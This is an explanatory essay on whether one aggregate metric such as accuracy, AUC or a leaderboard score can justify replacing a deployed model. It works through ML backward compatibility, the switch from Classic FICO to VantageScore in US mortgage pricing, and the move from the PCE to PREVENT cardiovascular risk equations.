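# Is a single aggregate metric a sound basis for approving a model update?

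## Update decisions and the metrics used to make them

A model update replaces a deployed predictive or language model with a new version or with a different model that does the same job. Lenders replace the scores that rank loan applicants, medical societies replace the equations that estimate a patient's risk of a heart attack, and software firms replace the language model behind a product. In each case, someone compares the incumbent (the model now in use) with the candidate (its proposed replacement) and decides whether to switch.

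That comparison often relies on an aggregate metric, a single number that summarises performance over a whole test population. Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems*, complained that teams updating their models looked at nothing else. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, make a similar complaint that language model releases depend almost entirely on average accuracy. But a single number is quick to compute and easy to check, and a team that chooses the metric in advance cannot pick its favourite result afterwards. Whether the number is a sound basis for approving an update depends on what it leaves out and on how replacing a model differs from adopting one.

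### Why a replacement is not just a new model

When a hospital buys its first risk model, it has to decide whether the model is better than having none. Replacing a model is a harder decision, because the hospital's staff, rules and other software have already adapted to the old one.

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical doctor who uses a model to predict which discharged patients will soon be readmitted to hospital. The model is right 95% of the time, and after a year the doctor has learned that its advice on elderly patients is safe to follow. The developer then installs a version that is right 98% of the time but makes its errors on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this and keeps trusting the model's advice on those patients, where it is now least reliable.

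Bansal and colleagues also tested the idea with paid online workers. Each worker judged 150 objects, and for each one could either accept a model's verdict or do the work themselves at a cost. Halfway through, the model improved from 80% to 85% accuracy. Workers whose improved model made errors on new kinds of object ended up with lower scores than workers who had kept the 80% model, but scores rose when the update added no new errors. The game was designed to make this effect visible. Accepting a wrong verdict cost four times what accepting a right one earned, so workers who always accepted the 80% model's verdicts would have made nothing on average, and they could profit only by knowing when to trust it. The harm also came from having to relearn when to trust the model, and performance settled again once workers had learned the new pattern. Harm of this kind is therefore temporary, while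 the gain in accuracy lasts as long as the model is in use.

Software cannot relearn in this way. Srivastava and colleagues describe a finance department that scans expense receipts with a text-recognition model and checks them against a list of fake company names, such as "G00gle llc." with zeros for the letter o. Engineers retrain the model on more data and its overall accuracy rises, but it now tends to read a zero as an "o". It reads the fake name as "Google llc.", which is not on the list, and the fraudulent receipt goes through. The instructions a company writes for a language model depend on the model in the same way. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studied models that judge whether a document answers a search query. When the model changed from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5, the rate of judgements that the older version got right and the newer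 one got wrong was 4.8% under one set of instructions and 11.5% under another.

A threshold is the score or risk at which a decision changes, such as whether to lend or prescribe, and people set it based on a particular model's outputs. In 2026 American cardiologists adopted new equations for the ten-year risk of heart attack and stroke, which give estimates about 40% to 50% lower than the old ones, according to Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle* (2026). Khan and Eaton explain in *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians* that the guideline therefore lowered the risk levels at which doctors start cholesterol treatment. Under the old thresholds, patients would have stopped qualifying for treatment without any change in their health.

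### The metrics

Accuracy is the share of cases that a model gets right. It requires a yes-or-no output, so a model that produces risks needs a threshold. It also gives every error the same weight, which is often wrong. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, use the example of a model that estimates, before an operation, the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Doctors often recommend the more extensive surgery when the risk is 10% or higher, which amounts to accepting up to nine needless extensive operations for each malignant tumour treated properly.

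Suppose a group of women have a true risk of 20%. Using a model that correctly reports 20% would lead to extensive surgery for all of them, and about four in five would be counted as misclassified. With a model that incorrectly reports 5%, none would have the surgery and about four in five would be counted as correctly classified, so the model with the false estimate has the higher accuracy. Van Calster and colleagues call a measure with this defect improper, and they find accuracy improper at most of the thresholds that matter in medicine.

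AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen person who had the event, such as a default or a heart attack, than to a randomly chosen person who did not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

Suppose a model predicted default risks of 30% and 10% for two borrowers who later defaulted, and 20%, 5% and 2% for three who repaid. Pairing each defaulter with each repayer gives six pairs. The model ranks five correctly and one incorrectly (the defaulter at 10% is below the repayer at 20%), so AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Medical papers often call AUC the C-statistic. It measures discrimination, which is how well a model ranks cases, regardless of the numbers it assigns to them.

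Credit analysts usually quote the Gini coefficient, which is 2 × AUC − 1. The Basel Committee's *Studies on the Validation of Internal Rating Systems* call it the "accuracy ratio", though it does not measure accuracy in the sense above. The rescaling adds no information but doubles every difference in AUC. Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, found an average AUC of about 0.85 for a widely used American credit score and about 0.91 for their own machine learning model. On the Gini scale, those figures are about 0.70 and 0.82, so the model's lead grows from six points to twelve.

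Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about ten of every hundred people it gives a 10% risk have the event. Analysts check calibration less often than discrimination, and in lending it is also harder to check. Defaults tend to cluster in bad years, so a gap between predicted and actual defaults may reflect the economy rather than the model. The Basel Committee's researchers concluded in 2005 that supervisors had no really powerful test of calibration.

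For language models the usual headline is a leaderboard score, and two different things go by that name. One is average accuracy on a fixed set of questions. The other comes from votes: users see two models' answers to the same request and pick the better one, and the operator of the leaderboard turns the votes into a ranking. As Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026), in *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, explain, recent leaderboards do this with a Bradley–Terry model, which assigns each language model a single strength. If A has strength a and B has strength b, the formula for the chance that A wins a vote is

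P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)).

A single strength score per model cannot show that users want different things. If 60% of voters always prefer A and 40% always prefer B, the fitted strengths are the same as if every voter chose A 60% of the time. *Utility is in the Eye of the User* (2020) argues more generally that a leaderboard reflects one view of what is valuable, and proposes that leaderboards publish enough statistics for each user to re-rank the models by their own priorities.

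### Three changes that one number can miss

Suppose a candidate update raises accuracy from 90% to 92% for nine tenths of the population and lowers it from 85% to 75% for the remaining tenth. Overall accuracy rises from 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 85 = 89.5% to 0.9 × 92 + 0.1 × 75 = 90.3%. Among 10,000 people, the model makes 180 fewer errors on the majority and 100 more on the minority, and the report to management shows an improvement of 0.8 points. The minority's loss of accuracy is a subgroup regression, which is a fall in performance for an identifiable part of the population.

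The smaller a group is, the smaller the gain elsewhere needed to hide its loss in an average. If a group makes up a tenth of the population, a gain of just over one point for everyone else offsets a ten-point fall for that group. If it makes up a hundredth, a gain of about half a point offsets a fall of fifty. Vote-based rankings also average over groups. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) shows that a model on Arena, a vote-based leaderboard, can be among the top few in one language and well outside them in another.

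A change in calibration can leave AUC unchanged, even when no averaging is involved. Suppose a candidate halves the odds that the incumbent gave to every patient. A 10% risk, which is odds of 1 to 9, becomes odds of 1 to 18, or a risk of about 5.3%. Every patient's predicted risk falls, but the patients stay in the same order. AUC depends only on which patient in each pair has the higher predicted risk, so it stays the same after any change that preserves order, however large. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues point out that dividing every risk from the ovarian model by 100 would not change its AUC, but a woman almost certain to have cancer would fall below the threshold for extensive surgery.

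Whether this matters depends on how people use the score. A lender that funds the thousand top-ranked applicants will fund the same people, but a doctor who treats patients above a fixed threshold will treat fewer of them. Under the current American guideline, doctors start drug treatment for mildly raised blood pressure at a ten-year cardiovascular risk of 7.5%, according to the American Heart Association's *Use of Risk Assessment to Guide Decision-Making for Blood Pressure Management* (2025). With the odds halved, the patient at 10% goes untreated, as does everyone else whom the incumbent model placed between 7.5% and roughly 14%.

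*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, which other researchers had tested on two million patients. NICE Framingham had an AUC of 0.776 and QRISK2-2011 had 0.771, so AUC alone slightly favours NICE Framingham. But NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At the usual 20% threshold, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, compared with 110 for the well-calibrated QRISK2-2011.

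AUC measures how well a model ranks people, and there is a good reason to check ranking first. If a model distorts the risks but preserves their order, an analyst can repair the distortion by rescaling the risks or moving the threshold, but no such rescaling will fix a model that ranks people badly. This defense of AUC assumes that someone makes the repair before the switch to the updated model.

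The third change is in which cases the model gets wrong. Suppose that in 10,000 test cases the candidate model corrects 400 of the current model's errors and makes 300 new ones.

| | Candidate right | Candidate wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent right | 8,200 | 300 | 8,500 |
| Incumbent wrong | 400 | 1,100 | 1,500 |
| Total | 8,600 | 1,400 | 10,000 |

An update that corrects 400 errors and introduces 300 new ones on a test set of 10,000 examples raises accuracy by one point, for example from 85% to 86%. The corrections are positive flips and the new errors are negative flips, and the change in accuracy is the difference between them. The same gain could have come from 100 corrections and no new errors, or from 1,000 corrections and 900 new errors.

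Published negative flip rates are not always directly comparable, because researchers divide by different totals. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, divide by all cases, which gives 3% here. Sheng and Lu divide by the cases that the incumbent got right, which gives 3.5%. Srivastava and colleagues add a measure based on the candidate's errors. Here, 1,100 of its 1,400 errors are old, so about one in five is an error that no one working with the incumbent has had reason to expect. Even retraining the same model from a different random start produces flips on this scale.

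The 300 new errors do more harm than old ones to the doctor with a year's experience and the finance department with its list of names. For someone new to the system, a new error is no worse than an old one, and a gain of one point describes the change well.

All three examples concern cases in the test set, but the metric provides no information about behaviour that no test covers. In a small manual comparison of versions of Anthropic's Claude models, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found one version that added explanatory text when instructed to return only code, and another that wrote JavaScript when instructed to write Python. Either change can break a program that expects the old format, and a test that grades only whether the answer is correct would miss both.

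### What the dispute is about

Approving or rejecting an update still requires aggregation, because it reduces many pieces of evidence to one decision, and any method of doing so trades some gains against some losses. A committee that studies twenty charts and then votes has implicitly decided how many errors in the majority are worth one in the minority, though it hasn't written the figure down. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues recommend that medical researchers report AUC, a calibration plot, a plot of the predicted risks and a measure of clinical usefulness such as net benefit, which subtracts false positives, weighted by their harm, from true positives. This is good advice about reporting, but a hospital that follows it must still decide whether to approve an update that raises AUC and lowers net benefit.

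So the dispute is over which number to use, what conditions to attach to it, and when to measure it. In the subgroup example, the candidate passes if any rise in accuracy is enough for approval, but fails if no tenth of the population may lose more than two points. It also fails without that condition if each error in the minority counts double, because the 100 errors added then outweigh the 180 avoided; the break-even weight is 1.8. Timing matters most where people have adapted. A test on stored patient records before the switch would have found the readmission model right 98% of the time, but only watching the doctor use it could have shown what happened to the elderly patients.

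## Replacing Classic FICO in US mortgage lending

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from American lenders and package them into securities for investors. For nearly thirty years, they accepted credit scores from only one family of models, Classic FICO. Scores run from 300 to 850, and a higher score means a safer borrower. The companies use the score to set a fee on each loan, so a change of model can change what people pay for a mortgage even if nothing about them has changed. In 2026, the companies began to accept a second model, VantageScore 4.0, and their regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), plans to retire Classic FICO in 2028.

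Two firms have money at stake. Fair Isaac Corp, known as FICO, sells Classic FICO and its intended successor, FICO 10T. Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, the three bureaus that collect Americans' credit records, jointly own VantageScore. Each side has published or paid for research that puts its own newer model ahead.

### From one score to two

The search for a successor began in 2014, and the Credit Score Competition Act of 2018 required the FHFA to set up a process for validating new models. In 2022 the agency approved both VantageScore 4.0 and FICO 10T. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's *Enterprise Credit Score Models and Credit Reports Initiative* (2026) describes both as more predictive than Classic FICO. Both use rent payments where records exist. They also use trended data, which tracks how a borrower's balances change over time, while Classic FICO uses a snapshot.

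Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac advised the FHFA to approve only FICO 10T and to reject three other FICO products and VantageScore 4.0, according to 2022 documents described in National Mortgage News' *Calls to rethink FHFA credit changes grow with FOIA reveals*. The Housing Policy Council, an industry group, obtained the documents through a freedom-of-information request. The FHFA overruled the two companies and added VantageScore 4.0. It redacted parts of the documents before releasing them, and FICO has called for the full analysis behind the recommendation.

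In July 2025, FHFA director Bill Pulte announced on X that lenders could use VantageScore 4.0 immediately, according to National Mortgage News' *Fannie, Freddie add VantageScore, keep tri-merge*. Lenders still could not use it in November, when Inman's *Why Fannie Mae And Freddie Mac Still Won't Accept VantageScore 4.0* (2025) explained that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac first had to publish fees tailored to the new score. A pilot with 50 lenders began on 1 May 2026, and on 9 September Fannie Mae's *VantageScore 4.0 Broad Lender Availability* (2026) opened the score to every approved lender.

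FICO 10T is further behind. On 24 November 2026 the FHFA set target dates of December 2027 for a pilot, April 2028 for a limited rollout and September 2028 for general use, when Classic FICO is to be retired, according to Baynes (2026) in *FHFA clears the decks for FICO 10T implementation and Classic FICO retirement*. Until then lenders can choose between Classic FICO and VantageScore, and many are already switching to VantageScore. VantageScore says its share of newly securitised mortgages rose from 5% in September to more than 20% in October, Rodriguez (2026) reports in *VantageScore captures over 20% of mortgage securitization market*.

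### Which score ranks borrowers better

VantageScore's *Head-to-Head Comparison* (2025) reported that the company's model predicted up to 49% more mortgage defaults than Classic FICO in the period before the pandemic. The company did the study itself, using loan records that Fannie Mae publishes. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, then reran the comparison and found almost no difference.

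Tobias Peter and Sissi Li of AEI object to how VantageScore's analysts compared their model with Classic FICO in National Mortgage News' *FICO isn't the problem. A premature two-score system is*. For Classic FICO, the analysts followed Fannie Mae's rule, which takes the middle of a borrower's three credit bureau scores, or the lower if there are only two. For their own model, they averaged the three. They also drew their most striking results from loans with a Classic FICO score of 720 or less.

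On all the loans, with the same rule for both models, AEI found a Gini coefficient of 38.5% for Classic FICO and 37.0% for VantageScore. But the tenth of loans that VantageScore rated riskiest contained 32.9% of defaults, against 32.0% for Classic FICO. VantageScore's defenders stressed this second result in National Mortgage News' *VantageScore 4.0's predictive power stands up to scrutiny*. Each company can therefore cite a figure from the same analysis that favors its model.

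The two results are compatible because they measure different things. AEI's Ginis mean that out of 10,000 pairs of one defaulter and one repayer, Classic FICO ranks 6,925 correctly and VantageScore 6,850. Those pairs come from the whole range of scores, and in many of them both borrowers have fairly safe scores. The share of defaults in the riskiest tenth depends only on who falls below one cut-off, so a model can be slightly better at identifying that tenth even if it is slightly worse at ranking the other borrowers.

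Which figure matters more depends on how the lender uses the score. For a lender that refuses the riskiest tenth of applicants and treats the rest alike, the 32.9% matters more. Fannie Mae divides borrowers into nine bands and charges each a different fee. It needs the score to rank borrowers correctly across the whole range, so the Gini is more relevant.

Neither gap is large. VantageScore catches nine more of every thousand defaults. Its defenders call this an enormous advantage that would identify tens of thousands of defaults earlier across the two companies' loans, but identifying even 20,000 more would take over two million defaults in total. Lenders had also already made these loans. A worse score might have led a lender to charge more or ask for a larger deposit, but not necessarily to refuse.

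The dispute also involves funding. VantageScore (2025) pointed out that FICO had sponsored past AEI events and demanded that AEI disclose any financial ties. The sponsorship is a reason to check AEI's work, but sponsoring an event is different from paying for this analysis, and VantageScore has a more direct interest in its own study.

### Loans that the incumbent selected

VantageScore answered the objection about averaging by repeating the analysis with the middle score. On loans made in 2019 to borrowers with a Classic FICO of 720 or less, its model's Gini was still 40.8% higher than Classic FICO's, and it captured 8.1% more defaults in the riskiest tenth. Averaging evidently had not produced its lead. But the new analysis kept the 720 limit, which can produce a lead by itself.

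If every borrower had a Classic FICO of exactly 700, Classic FICO could not rank them, so its Gini would be zero and any other score with a little information in it would have a higher Gini. A limit of 720 has a milder effect of the same kind, because it removes much of the variation in Classic FICO but less of the variation in VantageScore. According to Peter and Li, someone with a Classic FICO of 720 may have a VantageScore anywhere from 660 to 800.

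The effect can be large even when two scores are equally good. The table below groups 9,000 borrowers by two invented scores, A and B, with 1,000 borrowers in each cell. Each entry is the number who default.

| | B low | B middle | B high |
|---|---|---|---|
| A low | 160 | 80 | 40 |
| A middle | 80 | 40 | 20 |
| A high | 40 | 20 | 10 |

The table is symmetrical, so A and B have the same Gini, 0.30. If we drop the 3,000 borrowers with a high score on A, A has only two groups left to separate and its Gini falls to 0.18. B still has three groups, and its Gini is 0.31. An analyst who looked only at the remaining 6,000 borrowers would report that B's Gini was about 70% higher. The distortion is smaller with real credit scores because they overlap more than these two do. VantageScore's 40.8% also comes from a single year's loans, made just before a crisis. Some of that 40.8% may be real, but the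 limit makes it impossible to tell how much.

VantageScore's defenders reply that a stress test should concentrate on the borrowers most likely to default. That is reasonable for a lender considering VantageScore as a supplement, who needs to know whether it adds anything for borrowers Classic FICO has already marked as risky. But a lender replacing Classic FICO also loses its ability to separate those borrowers from safer ones, which the restricted sample doesn't measure. Choosing the sample by something other than either score, such as the size of the down payment, would test vulnerable borrowers without putting Classic FICO at this disadvantage.

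Even the full set of loans is a selected sample, because lenders used Classic FICO to decide whom to approve. In the invented example, dropping borrowers with low A scores, as a lender would, has almost the same effect as dropping those with high ones. A's Gini falls to 0.17 and B's stays at 0.30. On this reasoning, the published loan records understate how well Classic FICO ranks mortgage applicants, and its advantage may be larger than the narrow one AEI found.

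VantageScore's defenders maintain the opposite, that this survivorship bias only helps Classic FICO, but they don't explain why. Their view has some merit, because if lenders turned away good borrowers over a low Classic FICO score, the records don't show those mistakes. But the records also omit the defaults that lenders avoided by refusing bad borrowers, and nobody knows which omission has the larger effect.

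The records include people with a good Classic FICO score and a poor VantageScore. *Cracking the tape* (2024), a comparison by the actuarial consultancy Milliman, found VantageScores as low as 361 among loans on which no Classic FICO score was below 430, and noted that lenders using VantageScore might never have made some of those loans. The records mostly lack people with a poor Classic FICO score and a good VantageScore. These borrowers would newly qualify under VantageScore, and as Peter and Li point out, investors have no history from which to price them. A better aggregate computed on the same loans would not provide that history.

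### FICO's case for its own successor

FICO argues that FICO 10T is a better replacement for Classic FICO than VantageScore's model, and it reads the 2022 documents as proof that 10T won the official evaluation. VantageScore called this a misrepresentation and said its model is 13% more predictive of mortgage defaults than Classic FICO. That figure doesn't answer FICO's claim, because it compares VantageScore's model with Classic FICO rather than with 10T.

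*Analysis of credit bureau data and mortgage fit statistics* (Glowacki and Huff, 2026) compared the two candidates directly on six snapshots of credit bureau data, for all mortgages and separately for those backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and those insured by the Federal Housing Administration, a government agency. FICO 10T did better on all three measures of predictive power in every group. Glowacki and Huff work for Milliman, and FICO commissioned the report. Agreement across three measures makes it less likely that the choice of metric decided the result, but the choice of data could still have favoured FICO 10T.

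FICO also objects that VantageScore removed records of medical debts in collection from its model nearly two years after submitting it for evaluation. If so, lenders now use a different version from the one the FHFA validated. The change may have had little effect on predictions, but the evaluation of the earlier version cannot show that.

In July 2026 Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac released historical FICO 10T scores and extended their file of historical VantageScores. Nunes (2026), in *Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac release FICO 10T credit score data*, reports that the files cover loans acquired from roughly 2013 to 2025. The release does not rank the two scores, but lenders and investors can use the files to test both on the same loans, without relying on a sample chosen by either company. This comparison is also fairer than comparing either one with Classic FICO, because lenders used neither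 of the two newer scores to decide who received those loans. However, the files contain no data on applicants whom lenders turned away.

### The same score at a different risk

All of this concerns how the scores rank borrowers, but Fannie Mae's fees depend on the scores themselves. Scores are points on a scale that each company chooses, not probabilities, so a 760 from one company may not carry the same risk as a 760 from the other, even though both scales run from 300 to 850.

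Milliman compared Classic FICO scores and VantageScores on 4.07 million loans made between 2011 and 2023. The correlation between them was 0.73, which is low for two scores meant to measure the same thing. VantageScores were 1.44% higher on average, or about ten points for a typical borrower, and many more of them were above 800. Default rates fell steadily as scores rose under both models, so both ranked borrowers well.

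Milliman counted borrowers as having defaulted if they had ever been 90 days late. Between 640 and 740, default rates were about the same in matching VantageScore and Classic FICO bands. Above 740, the rate in a VantageScore band was about 41% higher than in the matching Classic FICO band. An investor who treated a VantageScore of 770 as equivalent to a Classic FICO of 770 would therefore underestimate the risk.

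It is less clear how much to correct for this. During the pandemic many borrowers stopped paying under special relief schemes, so Milliman repeated the analysis with loans made before 2020 and payments up to March 2020. The gap above 740 shrank to 17%. Below 700 it reversed, and borrowers in a VantageScore band defaulted less than those in the matching Classic FICO band. Milliman could not explain the pattern. It concluded that anyone putting VantageScore into an existing mortgage model must recalibrate first. The paper names no sponsor, though the firm had assessed FICO's newer scores in 2023.

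Fannie Mae did recalibrate at first. Fannie Mae's *Loan-Level Price Adjustment Matrix* (2026), dated 9 September, had separate grids of fees for the two scores. The fee is a percentage of the loan, which Fannie Mae charges once to the lender and the lender generally passes on. It depends on the score and on the loan-to-value ratio, the loan as a share of the home's price. These were the September fees for buying a home with a ratio of 75.01% to 80%:

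| Score | Fee under Classic FICO | Fee under VantageScore 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 780–799 | 0.375% | 0.625% |
| 760–779 | 0.625% | 0.875% |
| 740–759 | 0.875% | 1.250% |
| 720–739 | 1.250% | 1.375% |
| 700–719 | 1.375% | 1.750% |
| 640–659 | 2.250% | 2.750% |

For someone with a score of 770 borrowing $400,000 to buy a $500,000 home, the fee was 0.625%, or $2,500, if the lender used Classic FICO, and 0.875%, or $3,500, if it used VantageScore. Fannie Mae's fee for each VantageScore equaled its existing fee for a Classic FICO score 20 points lower.

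Subtracting a flat 20 points kept borrowers in the same order and so left the Gini unchanged, but it didn't match the errors Milliman had found. Milliman's figures supported a correction above 740 and none between 640 and 740, and its pre-pandemic figures supported a correction in the opposite direction below 700. Fannie Mae had later data, though, and may also have wanted a margin of safety with an unfamiliar score.

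The separate fee grids for the two scores lasted three weeks. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have applied the same fees to both scores since 1 October 2026, according to *Pulte targets FICO 'monopolies' while lenders shift to VantageScore* (Bolivar, 2026). Pulte said that two grids made "zero sense" and that the change followed feedback from lenders and consumers. The borrower with a VantageScore of 770 now pays $2,500. Simpler pricing has some value, but the same number represents different risks on the two scales, which is a good reason for two grids. If Milliman's gap above 740 persists, Fannie Mae is now charging too little for the risk on those loans.

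### Choosing the more favourable score

Lenders may choose either score for each loan, as long as they use the same one for every borrower on the loan, and they can obtain both before deciding. *FHFA sets target of September 2028 for full rollout of FICO 10T* (Once, 2026) reports that an executive at United Wholesale Mortgage, a large lender, described seeing perhaps thousands of borrowers with a Classic FICO of around 642 and a VantageScore of 708. On the $400,000 loan, the fee for a Classic FICO of 642 is $9,000. Using a VantageScore of 708 reduced the fee to $7,000 under September's separate grid. Under the shared grid, the fee is $5,500 if the Classic FICO fees have stayed at their September level.

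The borrower deserves part of that saving. Milliman found that among borrowers in the same Classic FICO band, those with higher VantageScores defaulted less, and that among borrowers in the same VantageScore band, those with lower Classic FICOs defaulted more. Someone with a Classic FICO of 642 and a VantageScore of 708 is therefore a better risk than someone with 642 on both, but a worse risk than someone with 708 on both. A fee that matched the risk would fall somewhere between $5,500 and $9,000, but the lender's choice of score sets it at $5,500.

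Other borrowers have the gap the other way round. Once quotes a loan originator who expects people with long credit histories to score lower on VantageScore than on Classic FICO. Their lenders can simply stay with Classic FICO, so their fees do not rise to make up for the fees that fall. (How a new credit model affects different racial groups is a separate matter.)

The loss of fees would occur even if both scores were calibrated on average. If a borrower's true score is 740 and each model independently produces 720 or 760 with equal chances, one model's errors cancel out over many such borrowers. But if lenders can pick the higher of two scores, they get 760 three times out of four and 720 only when both models are low. The average is then 750, ten points above the true score, although the borrowers are no safer.

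The size of this gain depends on how much the scores disagree. For two scores with the same average, the same standard deviation σ and a correlation of ρ, and with the usual bell-shaped distribution, taking the higher one adds on average

σ × √((1 − ρ) / π).

With Milliman's correlation of 0.73, the gain is about 0.29σ. If σ were 50 points, that would be about 15 points, most of the width of one of Fannie Mae's bands. If the two scores agreed perfectly, the gain would be zero. Evaluating either model on its own cannot detect this problem, because it arises from having both in use.

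In a separate paper, Milliman analyses the same problem using data on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac mortgages. It warns that with lender choice the two companies could take on more risk within each score band while collecting lower fees, and it estimates how much fees would have to rise to bring in the same total as before. But *Credit Allocation Shifts as a Result of Lender Choice* (Rossi, 2026), which examined 200,000 loans, found that higher fees could push borrowers with scores of 660 to 740 towards Federal Housing Administration loans and those above 760 towards private investors.

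The FHFA had foreseen this problem and concluded in 2022 that lenders should have to deliver both new scores on every loan, so that they could not choose between them. This would also have kept information that only one of the scores contains. But it would have required a second score on every application and more work on every lender's software.

The present policy instead aims to end FICO's monopoly. According to Peter and Li, FICO's royalty rose from about $0.60 a score in 2018 to $4.95 in 2025, and competition may well hold it down. But the royalties came to about $15 for a report from all three bureaus, while the choice of score can change the fee on a single loan by thousands of dollars. If a borrower's fee falls by more than their lower risk justifies, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac lose the difference, and they may eventually recover it by charging everyone more.

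It will take years to see how the change has turned out, because most mortgages that default do so long after the lender makes them. Lenders must mark each loan priced on VantageScore with a code, and Fannie Mae (2026) has arranged for the loan files it publishes for investors to carry either Classic FICO or VantageScore from October. But lenders have to deliver only the score they chose, so in those files a loan with a VantageScore of 708 may look the same whether the borrower's Classic FICO was 642 or 720.

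## Replacing the equations that estimate heart risk

American doctors decide whether to offer a healthy patient a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, partly by estimating the patient's chance of a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years. From 2013, their guidelines recommended the pooled cohort equations (PCE) for this estimate. In 2023, a group of scientists advising the American Heart Association published a replacement called PREVENT, short for Predicting Risk of cardiovascular disease EVENTs, and the cholesterol guideline of March 2026 adopted it.

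A ten-year risk of 7.5% should mean the same thing whichever model produces it, unlike a mortgage score, so doctors could in principle change models and keep their threshold. But the two models' risk estimates differed so much that doing this would have withdrawn statin recommendations from millions of people.

The PCE are based on five research studies, with data from the late 1960s to the early 1990s. They require a patient's age, total and HDL cholesterol, systolic blood pressure, smoking, diabetes and use of blood pressure drugs, and have separate versions for women and men and for Black and White patients. PREVENT is based on more recent data on over three million adults, partly from medical records. It omits race and adds kidney function, body mass index and current statin use. PREVENT covers ages 30 to 79, while the PCE start at 40, and it can also estimate risk over 30 years.

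Under the old guideline, doctors recommended statins to adults aged 40 to 75 with a PCE risk of 7.5% or more, and considered them for those with a risk of 5% to 7.5%. Some patients qualified regardless of their predicted risk, for example because they had diabetes or very high cholesterol.

### Equal ranking, unequal risks

Lee, Onwuzurike and colleagues (2025), in *PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure*, tested both models on 193,885 members of a Californian health plan. The members were 40 to 75 years old in 2013, had no diabetes or history of heart attack or stroke, and had not taken statins in the previous two years. Over the next ten years, 6,528 of them had a heart attack or stroke or died of coronary heart disease. The C-statistic was 0.725 for the existing model, the PCE, and 0.723 for PREVENT, so the PCE ranked about two more pairs correctly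 in every thousand, a difference well within the margin of error.

PREVENT predicted much lower risks than the PCE. It put 23,589 people, about 12% of the cohort, at a risk of 7.5% or more. Lee and colleagues' event counts and rates imply that the PCE put roughly 56,000 people, or 29%, in that range. Among people whom the PCE placed at 10% or more, the average predicted risk was 16.8%, but only 8.0% had an event. Among those whom PREVENT placed at 10% or more, the average predicted risk was 12.0%, and 11.6% had an event.

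The C-statistics did not reflect these differences, and they don't help in choosing which model to trust elsewhere. Among Chinese men, *Validation and Recalibration of PCE, China-PAR, and PREVENT Models for Estimating ASCVD* found C-statistics of 0.675 for the PCE and 0.685 for PREVENT, yet the PCE overestimated risk by 35% and PREVENT underestimated it by 29%.

### Changing the equations alone

In *Projected Changes in Statin and Antihypertensive Therapy Eligibility With the AHA PREVENT* (2024), Diao, Shi and colleagues estimated what would happen if doctors adopted PREVENT but kept the old thresholds. They used data from a federal survey that includes physical exams and blood tests of a representative sample of Americans. Among adults aged 40 to 79 with no history of heart attack, stroke or heart failure, the mean ten-year risk was 9.0% under the PCE and 4.6% under PREVENT.

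The number of adults receiving or recommended statins fell from 81.8 million to 67.5 million, a drop of 14.3 million, or 17%. But most of the 81.8 million were already taking statins or qualified for a reason other than predicted risk. Of the 19.3 million who qualified on predicted risk alone and were not yet taking statins, about three quarters lost their recommendation. Only four people in the survey gained one, all with poor kidney function.

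The number of adults receiving or recommended statins fell by 9.9 million among men and 4.3 million among women. The share fell by 9.9 percentage points among Black adults and 8.0 points among White adults.

Diao and colleagues then projected the effects on health. About 40% of people whose doctors should recommend a statin take one, so 14.3 million fewer recommendations would mean about 5.8 million fewer people on the drug. Those who lost eligibility had a median risk of 5.3% under PREVENT, and statins cut risk by about a quarter. Multiplying 5.8 million by 5.3% and then by 25% gives roughly the 77,000 additional heart attacks and strokes they projected over ten years. Their total was 107,000 after including the effect of fewer prescriptions for blood pressure drugs.

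The projection uses PREVENT's lower risks, so it isn't a product of the PCE's overestimates. With the PCE's median of 10.4% for the same people, the figure for statins would be about 150,000. But the projection assumes that doctors would follow the new numbers mechanically, and it leaves out people already taking statins, whose doctors might stop prescribing them. A separate analysis of the same federal survey, summarised in the American College of Cardiology's *ASCVD Risk Estimates Using the PREVENT Equations*, found that 17.3 million people would lose their recommendation for statins. According to U.S. Medicine's *VA Researchers Helped Lead Study on Overestimation of ASCVD Risk*, 4.1 million of them were already taking statins.

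### Had the old threshold overtreated people?

PREVENT's supporters reply that these patients had crossed the threshold only because the PCE overestimated their risk. The evidence for this overestimation is strong. The PCE overestimated risk in the Californian cohort, and in *External Validation of the American Heart Association PREVENT Cardiovascular Disease Risk Equations*, Scheuermann, Brown and colleagues (2024) also found PREVENT better calibrated than the PCE in a national sample followed for deaths. If 7.5% was the right threshold for treatment, a more accurate model should lead to fewer prescriptions, and the 14.3 million were being overtreated.

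Whether 7.5% was the right treatment threshold is a separate question. At a true risk of 5.3%, doctors must treat about 75 people for ten years to prevent one heart attack or stroke, compared with about 38 at the 10.4% risk that the PCE gave the same patients. Statins also raise the risk of diabetes, and Diao and colleagues projected 57,800 fewer new cases if eligibility fell, or about three for every four additional heart attacks or strokes. Many patients would accept the drug given that tradeoff, and Diao and colleagues cite earlier analyses in which statins did more good than harm, at a reasonable cost, at risks below 7.5% and even below 5%.

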